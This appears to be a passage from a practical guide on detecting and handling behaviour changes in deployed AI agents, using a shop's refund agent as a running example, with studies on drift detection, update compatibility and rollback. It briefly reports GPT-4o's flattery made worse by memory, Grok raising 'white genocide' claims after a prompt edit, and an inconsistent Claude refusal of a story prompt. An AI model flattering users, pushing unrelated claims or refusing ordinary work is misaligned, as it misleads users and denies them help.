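Most AI products begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't normally see. An edit to the prompt takes effect as soon as the company deploys it, with no retraining. This let OpenAI reduce GPT-4o's flattery on a Sunday night, before it restored the old model.

Harmful edits to a system prompt take effect just as fast. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In one, in May, Grok raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could see later edits.

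A developer can also unintentionally make a deployed system worse by editing its prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to Claude's prompt on 16 April 2026, to write at most 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic wanted to make a wordy new model more concise, and several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

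About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the program sometimes seemed to freeze. The company explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, some complained that Claude had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks.

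These changes affected people who used Claude Code, the office product Cowork or Anthropic's kit for building agents, but not developers who called the model directly through the API. Whether such a change would affect the shop owner depends on how the refund platform's maker had connected to Claude, which the owner may not know.

### Tools, memory and the world outside

An agent's tools supply much of the information it acts on. Suppose the courier's tracking service starts reporting delivery times in a different time zone. A parcel that arrived late on Monday evening now appears to have arrived on Tuesday, so the agent accepts a return one day after the shop's deadline. The agent has applied the policy as before, but to a different date. Adding a tool can also make new mistakes possible. If the owner lets the agent issue discount codes, it may offer them to customers who only wanted to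 know where their parcel was.

Memory gradually changes an agent's behaviour as the agent records its own work. For example, the owner might allow a loyal customer a refund after 40 days, and the agent might save a note that the owner accepts late returns. The agent then approves a late refund for the next customer, and two approved exceptions look even more like a policy. OpenAI saw some cases of memory making GPT-4o's flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

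An agent can also lose memory that it needs. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete Claude's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made strange choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

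Finally, performance can fall even when nothing in the system has changed. Customers may send more of the claims the agent handles badly, as they might after Christmas, and fraudsters may learn which false stories it accepts. If the owner shortens the returns window on the shop's website but forgets to update the agent's instructions, the agent will keep giving answers based on the old window.

Providers' post-mortems are good evidence that these causes are real, since the companies can inspect their own systems and have little reason to invent embarrassing faults. But they are poor evidence of how common each cause is, because companies mostly write them after many users have complained. A fault that affects only refund claims in one small shop is unlikely to lead to a post-mortem.

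### Changed behaviour or lost ability

A decline in a model's performance may not mean that the model has become less capable, though users often conclude that it has. An early dispute about GPT-4 shows why. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

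Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without checking any of them. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The model's usual guess had changed, which is not evidence that it had lost an ability.

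Chen and colleagues later used an equal mix of prime and other numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. That suggests the March version was doing more than guessing. But they attributed part of the drop to the June version being less willing to follow an instruction to reason step by step, which is again a change in behaviour. The original paper also reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, and that the test hadn't checked whether the code was correct.

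Both versions of GPT-4 are obsolete, but the distinction still matters to a user because the remedies differ. If the refund agent has started writing "$25.00 (approved)" where the payment system expects "25.00", a clearer instruction may fix it. If the agent can no longer read order numbers in photographs, rewording the instructions won't help, and the owner will have to give that job to another model or a person. Until the owner acts, the effect on the shop is the same in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can badly disrupt people who have built their work around the old version.

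### How a better system can be worse for its user

An update can raise a system's average score and still break tasks that used to work. Suppose an agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and 5% of tasks are negative flips, which the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. For 1,000 emails, the results are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 750 | 50 |
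| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 100 |

The new version corrects 100 of the old version's errors and introduces 50 new ones, for a net gain of 50 emails. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 150 negative flips. At 150, all of the new version's errors would be on emails that the old version handled correctly.

Now suppose the owner has learnt exactly which 200 emails the old version gets wrong and handles those personally, so no mistakes reach customers. If the owner keeps the same routine after the update, the 50 negative flips go out unchecked and cost $2,000, at $40 each. The owner also still spends time on 100 emails that the agent could now handle. The update would eventually save work, because only 150 emails now need a person, but the losses start immediately, before the owner has found out which emails those are.

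Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this effect on people in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, and could accept an AI's advice or decide for themselves. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern, so workers learnt when to overrule it. When an update made the AI more accurate but moved some of its mistakes to cases where workers had learnt to trust it, the worker and the AI together could do worse than before.

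The task was artificial and its error patterns were much simpler than a language model's. A shop owner would probably have a vaguer idea of the agent's weaknesses, and so would lose less knowledge when those weaknesses changed. But the owner would also find it harder to learn the new pattern. Bansal and colleagues checked whether ordinary retraining produces such updates on real data too, using predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. In all three areas, more accurate models made errors on cases that the earlier models had got right.

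A user's own adjustments can also turn an improvement into a problem. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work better than earlier models. Developers who told those models to verify their answers should delete the instruction, because it makes Opus 5 check too much. An owner who had sensibly told the refund agent to check every order twice might find the better model slower and more expensive.

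### Training updates to stay compatible

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it keeps what the old version got right. In the example, the new version keeps 750 of the old version's 800 successes, a compatibility score of 93.75%. They proposed making this part of training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They add a penalty:

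total loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss on a training example. D equals L if the old version got that example right, and zero if it got it wrong. With λ set to 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right therefore counts twice as much as any other mistake. A higher λ preserves more of the old successes but limits how much the model can improve elsewhere. The researchers found that they could often make the new version much more compatible with the old one with only a small loss of accuracy.

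Later work extended the idea to larger models. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained new image classifiers to imitate the old version, with extra weight on the images it had classified correctly. This reduces negative flips without teaching the new model the old one's mistakes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to language models in *MUSCLE*. They trained a small add-on that draws on both the old and new versions, which reduced negative flips by up to 40% when they moved tasks from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

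A 40% reduction would still leave 30 of the 50 negative flips in the example. The provider would also have to apply the methods, since a customer who rents a model can't normally retrain it or combine it with its predecessor. Even a willing provider could protect only the successes it had examples of, such as correct answers to its own test questions, and it wouldn't have the shop's record of which late-parcel claims the old agent had settled correctly.

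## Noticing that the system has changed

No provider can tell the shop owner which refund emails an update will break, so the owner has to watch for changes. It takes very little effort to write down the model name, version and reasoning setting that the product displays, and to read the release notes when one of them changes. If the platform allows it, the refund agent should use a model name pinned to one version rather than one the provider can point at newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that wasn't pinned. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

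Labels and release notes reveal only some changes. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, through the chat interfaces that consumers use. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms, stated their confidence and gave a short reason. Three changes stood out:

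| Chatbot | What changed in the answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Comments on the actions grew from about 31 to 90 characters, and confidence in those scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5 | A renamed menu option, a missing one, and release notes saying that accounts were moving to a new version in phases |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On six days, comments were about 16% longer and neutral scores twice as common | Nothing, unless the user asked for the model's knowledge cutoff, which had moved from January to August 2026 |
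| Claude Opus 5 | On five days, neutral scores rose from 0.3% to 8% at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14% at another | Nothing, and the published system prompt had not changed |

Mistral's change lasted for the rest of the month, but both Claude models went back to their usual behaviour. Vasilyev found these shifts only because the questions were the same every day.

### Building a saved test set

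The shop owner can do the same with a saved test set, which is a collection of tasks with known good answers to rerun from time to time. Fifty old emails would be manageable. Most should be typical requests, but some should be cases where a mistake is expensive, such as a second claim on an order the shop has already refunded. The set also needs claims that the agent should refuse, because an agent that had started approving too many claims would still pass a test made up only of valid ones. A few emails that the agent currently gets wrong can show whether an update has made it more useful.

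Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon wanted to detect damage from compressing a model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), they recommend leaving out tasks whose result is unlikely to change. They ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those nearly halved the set, but the remaining questions still included 86% of those on which one compressed version's result differed from the original's, and 89% for another.

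Borderline emails would make the shop's set more sensitive in the same way. But the owner should also keep the easy emails where a mistake would be serious. Compression usually changes a model slightly, whereas an update may replace it with a different model that fails at something the old one always got right.

Everything except the agent should stay the same between runs. The owner needs to restore the copy of the order records each time, start each email in a fresh conversation, and fix the date the agent sees. If the date isn't fixed, a valid claim under a 30-day returns policy will be invalid a month later, and the agent will seem to have failed when it correctly refuses it. The order of the questions can also matter. Vasilyev's chatbots gave more similar answers in two runs on the same day than in runs on consecutive days, most likely because the questions came in a new order each day.

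The owner should check the agent's decisions against the correct answers rather than rely on signs such as how consistent its replies are. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell as conversations grew longer, while its replies became more alike and still read coherently. None of the quality monitors the researchers tried gave a reliable warning. If a language model does the checking, the owner should also record that model's version, because a change in it can look like a change in the agent.

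### How often to run it, and how many times

The owner should run the set after any announced update, after any change to the agent's own instructions, tools or policy, and regularly in between to catch unannounced changes. Sonnet's six unusual days fell within a single week, so a weekly check would have had a six-in-seven chance of falling on one of them, and a monthly check only a one-in-five chance.

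Each task needs more than one run because an unchanged system doesn't always give the same result. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed items. The model rejected a similar number each time, nine and then eight, but gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18. Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice with identical settings and a temperature of zero, and 1.3% of its results still changed. With different hardware or serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% changed.

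Suppose the agent handles a borderline email correctly nine times out of ten. A single run will fail 10% of the time, but at least two out of three runs will fail only 2.8% of the time. Running each email three times and using the majority result therefore removes most of the chance failures. The 50 emails still count as 50 tasks, not 150.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose the agent passed 47 of the 50 tasks before an update and passes 41 now. The change could have come about in several ways, including these two:

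| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 41 | 39 |
| Newly fail | 6 | 8 |
| Newly pass | 0 | 2 |
| Failed both times | 3 | 1 |
| **p** | **0.03** | **0.11** |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the system hasn't changed. It comes from an exact version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every task that had the same result both times. If the system hasn't changed, each remaining task is as likely to have gone from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

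In case A, all six coins land the same way. The probability of six heads is 1/64, and doubling it to allow for six tails gives

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

In case B, there are ten coins, and at least eight land the same way. Eight heads can occur in 45 ways, nine in 10 ways and ten in one way, out of 1,024 possible results:

p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.11

The agent has lost six tasks overall in both cases, but that loss is less surprising when ten results have changed than when only six have. The two newly passed tasks in case B also suggest that some results are changing by chance. An owner who compared only the totals, as if the two runs had used different emails, would get a p-value of about 0.12 in both cases and miss the stronger evidence in case A. Kübler and colleagues test only for decline, which halves the p-values, but the figures in the table are better suited to an owner who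 wants to detect changes in either direction.

The coin-toss argument doesn't hold if the owner chose the emails because the agent had just passed them. Suppose the agent gets each of 50 such emails right 88% of the time. When the owner runs them again, about six will fail, and none can newly pass because they all passed before. The test then gives p = 0.03 even though nothing has changed. To avoid this, the owner should choose the emails first, then run the whole set afresh and use those results as the baseline.

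A failure can matter even when the p-value is large. One of the eight newly failing emails in case B might involve a double refund, so the owner should read all eight and run each one ten more times. If an email that used to pass now fails every time, the agent has a problem with that email, whatever the p-value for the set.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With a threshold of 0.05, a single check of an unchanged system has up to a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If 52 weekly checks were independent and each had the full 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. The owner could divide 0.05 by the number of checks in a year, but a weekly check would then need 12 new failures and no new passes to set off an alarm, and a monthly check would need nine. It's usually better to keep the ordinary threshold and, after an alarm, run the set again before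 changing anything.

A test set of fifty tasks can reveal only a large change. If the agent's failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the shop's losses would rise from $80 to $320 a month, but the agent would fail only about one of the fifty tasks. The owner therefore still needs to check a sample of real refunds.

### Tracking a model's log probabilities

People who reach a model through an API can watch it much more closely. Chauvin and colleagues developed a method called log-probability tracking. Along with each token, some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model calculated. These numbers carry much more information than the token alone. A model might answer "Hello" on Monday and Tuesday, but if the probability of "Hello" has dropped from 80% to 60%, something has probably changed.

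The method sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. That is enough because most modifications, such as further training or compression, alter weights throughout the model and so affect its response to almost any input. The log probabilities also vary a little when nothing has changed, so the researchers collect several samples from each of two periods and average them for each token. They then calculate the distance between the periods:

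S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

n is the number of different tokens the API returned, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. If three tokens' averages changed by 0.02, 0.20 and 0.18, S would be 0.40/3, or about 0.13.

To find out whether a distance that large could be due to chance, the researchers pool all the samples and repeatedly divide them into two groups at random. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a distance at least as large as the real one. If it is very small, the model has probably changed.

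Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small open models. One alternative asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each question. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The table shows how well each method told altered models from unaltered ones (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing) and what a year of hourly checks would cost at GPT-4.1's prices.

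| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in their accuracy is uncertain. But log-probability tracking costs less than a thousandth as much. It was also more sensitive to small changes, and could detect a single step of further training.

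The researchers then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous set and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule had to be this strict because they ran more than 4,500 checks a day, and a threshold of 5% would have produced over 200 false alarms a day even if no model had changed.

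They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

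The method works only where an API returns log probabilities. Just 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. A provider can also block the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Because the method queries the model directly, it would not detect changes that the refund platform made to the agent's instructions or tools.

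### Methods that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes without log probabilities. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, tiny fluctuations in an unchanged model make its answer alternate between the two. After even a slight modification, the model usually gives the same token every time.

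B3IT sends very short prompts three times each and keeps the ones whose answers vary. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference, and later checks need only three samples from each of five prompts. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, with an AUROC of 0.9. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.88 at a cost of $67.

The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size, and customers who read the changelog could have learnt of this without testing.

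Other tests check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each reply from an API with 100 replies to the same prompt from a genuine copy of the model, run by the tester. The test ranks the replies by how predictable their wording is for the genuine model. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The test often detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight, but mostly missed 8-bit versions.

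A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The test adjusts for legitimate differences in configuration, which tend to shift all the replies together, then counts the replies that still look out of place. An audit uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% for the 26 honest endpoints. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never caught it.

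Both substitution tests need the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use them to check Claude or GPT, whose weights aren't public.

These methods can detect changes that make no difference to the user. One of the 37 suspected changes probably affected only how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. When Zhu and colleagues tried model equality testing on a Mistral model, it raised an alarm every time because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21%. A technical alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to run the saved test set, which shows whether the agent still handles refunds properly.

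### When users say a model has got worse

Complaints can be the earliest sign of a real fault, as they were when Anthropic's edits made Claude Code worse in 2026. A provider's failure to find a fault doesn't prove there is none. OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, and found gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). A user called johnzfitch later traced a problem with running tools to a release from 1 October 2025, which came out four weeks before OpenAI published its findings (*Ghost in the Codex Machine*). By this user's account, OpenAI merged a fix the day after receiving the explanation and benchmarks in January 2026.

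Users can also be right that something has changed but wrong about what. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of people protested that the newer models lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each repeated five times. The models' empathy scores hadn't changed, but the balance between caution and engagement had shifted. If customers told the shop owner that the agent had become unfriendly, it would be worth checking whether the agent had started refusing more claims.

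A single bad experience may be due to chance. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, describes how Claude refused to help with a story about aliens and religion, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. This shows that Claude was inconsistent, but not that it had gotten worse. In a poll of 168 readers, half said they had noticed Claude pushing back harder, though people with a complaint were probably more likely to vote.

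Answers can also get worse because a conversation has grown long. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy dropped within the first 20 turns even though the tasks got no harder and the model stayed the same. A user who then switches to a rival model in a new conversation may credit the rival with an improvement that came from starting over. Someone replying in the OpenAI forum thread *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan* makes this point and suggests trying the original model in a new conversation before blaming it.

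People's standards also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models with fixed versions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and can vote that both are bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years.

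Harder questions explained little of this. Adjusting for the prompts' language, length and difficulty reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, although the researchers couldn't read the prompts. Individual voters became harsher over time, but novelty wearing off can't fully explain the rise, because people who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The most likely reason is that better models had raised everyone's expectations, though voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes. The voters were interested enough in AI to compare models for free, so the effect may be weaker among a shop's customers.

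Rising standards could also distort the results of the shop's own test set. If the owner marks replies by tone or clarity, a drop from 47 passes to 41 might mean the owner has become stricter. Side-by-side judgements seem more stable. In 2024, when voters preferred one of two answers, they chose the stronger model's about as often in August as in January.

None of these studies tests whether people notice a real change without being told about it. To test this, a researcher would have to secretly switch some users to another version and then ask all users whether anything was different. Chatbot Arena hid the models' names until people had voted, but the models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed never changed.

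A shop owner who has saved the agent's old replies can run a small blind test to check whether its replies have got worse. An employee pairs 20 old replies with the agent's new replies to the same emails, removes the dates and shuffles each pair, and the owner picks the better reply in each. If the old and new replies are equally good, the owner should pick the old one about half the time. Picking the old one 15 or more times would be good evidence of a decline (p = 0.04). Because the owner judges both sets on the same day, a rise in the owner's standards over time can't explain the result.

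## What to do when the system's behaviour has shifted

Suppose a weekly run of the saved test set produces six new failures, and five of them are refunds on orders paid for with gift cards. The shop owner doesn't yet know whether the provider has replaced the model, the platform's maker has edited its instructions, or something has changed in the order records. Finding out may take days. In the meantime, the owner can take away the agent's permission to pay and go back to approving each refund.

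It makes sense to start approving refunds by hand on suspicion alone, because the shop makes only about 13 a day and approving them takes about 13 minutes. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, letting the agent carry on would lose the shop about $27 a day. The agent can keep answering questions about deliveries if it still passes the test emails on that subject.

The owner should also check the refunds the agent has paid since the last clean run. If that was the previous week's run, there are about 93 refunds, which would take an hour and a half to check. The owner should start with the gift cards and any refunds that the payment system is still holding.

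Before changing anything else, the owner needs to save each email the agent handled badly, the order record as the agent saw it, the agent's reply and log, the time, and the model name, version and settings. The provider may replace the version again tomorrow, and then nobody could reproduce the fault. Once these are saved, it's best to change one thing at a time. An owner who rewrites the instructions, clears the agent's memory and switches models all at once won't learn which change made the difference.

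### Going back to an earlier version

The quickest fix is often to roll back to the version that worked. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back an update to its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had detected more responses that triggered content flags.

A user can roll back only if the provider still offers the old version and the product lets the user choose it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes "auto-updated" names that always point to the latest stable model. A user who relied on such a name would have to find out which fixed version it previously pointed to and whether that version is still available.

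A rollback also leaves some problems in place. Customers keep the money they received by mistake, and the agent's memory may contain notes from the faulty period. If the cause is a change in the courier's data, the old model will fail too. The owner should therefore run the saved test set on the old version before trusting it again. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments with simulated robots, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour had drifted after an upgrade.

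Providers eventually retire fixed versions, and the notice they give varies widely. OpenAI promises its API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with only about two weeks' notice. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Companies that resell access set their own notice periods. Databricks' *Retired models policy* sets a retirement date 30 or 90 days ahead, and DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice.

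The table shows how many new refund requests the shop would receive in each period, and what it could conclude with 95% confidence if it tested a replacement on all of them and found no errors.

| Policy | Minimum notice | New refunds in that time | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | 2,400 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | 1,200 | 0.25% |
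| Anthropic | 60 days | 800 | 0.4% |
| Databricks | 30 days | 400 | 0.75% |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | 187 | 1.6% |

An owner who needs to establish the 0.5% limit on new emails can do so within Anthropic's notice period only if they start within about two weeks of the announcement. DigitalOcean's notice period is too short for this. The jeweller needs 15 months of refunds, which is longer than the notice period under any of these policies.

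Actual notice can also differ from the general rule. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it also gave three months' notice that several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, and it doesn't explain in its list of retirements why they get less than six months. A December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives no minimum notice, only "earliest" shutdown dates about a year after each model's release.

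It helps to check how long a model is expected to stay available before building on it. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Opus 4.6 before February 2027 or Claude Opus 5.5 before late September 2027. Choosing the newer model could let the system's owner avoid one forced switch to another model.

The shop may never receive the provider's warning, because the provider's customer is the company that runs the refund platform. Make, an automation service, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. If the refund agent stops working, the owner notices at once. If it is automatically switched to a new model instead, it keeps handling messages, and the owner may not notice the change until its errors reach customers.

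### When no earlier version exists

If the old version is gone, the same model may still be offered elsewhere. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model that Anthropic has retired could remain available there for a while. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, though this is more likely to suit a large company than a shop.

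A business can avoid retirement by running its own copy of a model with public weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models. This requires suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. Renting the same model from a hosting company doesn't give the same protection, since nearly all the unannounced changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in models with public weights.

Sometimes the cause is a setting that the owner can change back, such as the reasoning effort. The owner should test the system after changing it, because the name of a setting doesn't guarantee what it does. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned under ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, and it didn't restore the old level until 4 February.

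If none of this works, the owner has to treat the new version as a new agent. They can try clearer instructions, or give the jobs it now does badly to a person. If a tenth of the shop's refunds involve gift cards, handling those refunds by hand takes perhaps 40 minutes a month, which may be less work than looking for another agent.

### Re-testing without starting again

The owner can reuse the emails behind the 598 clean refunds to test a new version, since those refunds don't establish anything for certain about it. Each email already has a checked decision, so the owner can run the new version on a copy of the order records as they stood at the time and compare its decisions with the approved ones in a spreadsheet. If 15 differ, the owner reads only those cases, which takes 15 minutes instead of ten hours. If none of the differences is an error, the new version has met the 0.5% limit for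 emails like those.

A spreadsheet can compare amounts but can't judge whether a reply is polite, so the owner should read a sample. The emails also become outdated as customers and products change. If the owner edits the instructions to fix a failure, they should use fresh emails for the final count, as in the original trial. The owner should still run borderline emails several times, since Anthropic no longer lets developers lower the temperature of its recent models.

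The next step is to run the new version on live emails without letting it act, which engineers call shadow running. Qin and colleagues compared direct replacement with a staged upgrade that included sandbox tests, shadow running, limited activation and monitoring. Over six rounds of upgrades to a simulated robot, direct replacement had a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of its activations were unsafe. The staged upgrade had a success rate of 67.4% and no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults that sandbox tests had missed. The researchers deliberately included harmful upgrades, so these rates don't predict how often a commercial update goes wrong.

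For the shop, shadow running is the same as the suggestions-only stage. The owner can then restore permissions in the original order, starting with the refunds where an error costs least. Refunds up to $25 needed only 75 clean trials, so the agent could be paying those again within days, and gift cards would come later.

### Finding abilities that have disappeared

An owner who has a good description of the old system can save work by testing only the parts that may have changed. Nayyar and colleagues developed a method for this. Their example is a rover that collects rock samples. Before an update, it could take a sample whenever its battery was at least half charged, but now it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know about the change will schedule more samples than the rover can collect.

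New abilities are easy to spot in recordings of the rover at work. If the old description says the rover can't take a sample with a nearly flat battery, and a recording shows it doing so, the description must be wrong. Lost abilities are harder to spot. If the rover now needs a full battery to take a sample, every successful sample in the recordings will start with one, which the old description also allows. The recordings may not show any failed attempts either, because a rover that plans its own route will recharge before trying.

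The method therefore looks for detours. It requires the rover to be in a mode where it always takes the fewest possible steps. The program works out the shortest route that the old description allows between the start and end of a recorded journey. Suppose that route has six steps, but the rover took eight because it went to recharge before sampling. Then something that used to be possible no longer is. The program finds the first step at which the two routes differ, in this case the sampling, and marks everything in the old description about that action as uncertain.

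The program then tests the uncertain facts one by one. It takes a recorded situation in which sampling worked, removes only the full charge, and has the rover try again in a simulator. If the rover can't take the sample, the charge matters. For actions that don't appear in the recordings, the program chooses questions the same way the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does.

Nayyar and colleagues tried the method on six standard planning problems, using one recording of ten actions for each. In the Rovers problem, the description has 402 entries. When half had changed, the method needed 61 questions on average, while the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which starts from nothing, needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest problem, the numbers of questions were 6.5 and 15.

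The older algorithm gets every entry right if it runs to the end, but the new method can leave outdated entries in place because it rechecks an entry only when a recording conflicts with it. When more than half the entries had changed, the updated description was at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems. When all of them had changed, the researchers could report only that accuracy was at least 50%. They don't say how much change makes it better to start again. They also assume that an action always has the same result and that the program can observe everything relevant, neither of which is true of a refund agent.

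If the agent now avoids paying gift-card claims, its list of completed refunds won't show the change, because every refund on the list is correct. The owner can look for cases that used to take one reply and now take three, requests for photographs the agent doesn't need, and claims it passes to the owner. Another sign would be a drop in the number of gift-card claims the agent settles alone, for example from 30 of the 40 the shop gets each month to 12. To test whether the payment method makes the difference, the owner can take an email that the agent still handles well, change only the payment method to a gift card, and run it several times.

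It's also worth testing a few emails of kinds that seem unaffected. A refund agent doesn't always take the shortest route, so some lost abilities won't cause a noticeable detour. An owner who investigates only the detours they notice will keep some outdated beliefs about what the agent can do.

### Updating the user's own habits

A new version may need different instructions, even if it is better. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave 1,893 people a picture to reproduce and at least ten attempts to describe it to an image generator. They assigned some participants to DALL-E 2 and others to its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they were using. A program scored how closely each generated image resembled the original picture.

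People with DALL-E 3 did better, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts again on DALL-E 3. If Q is the quality of the result, then

total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

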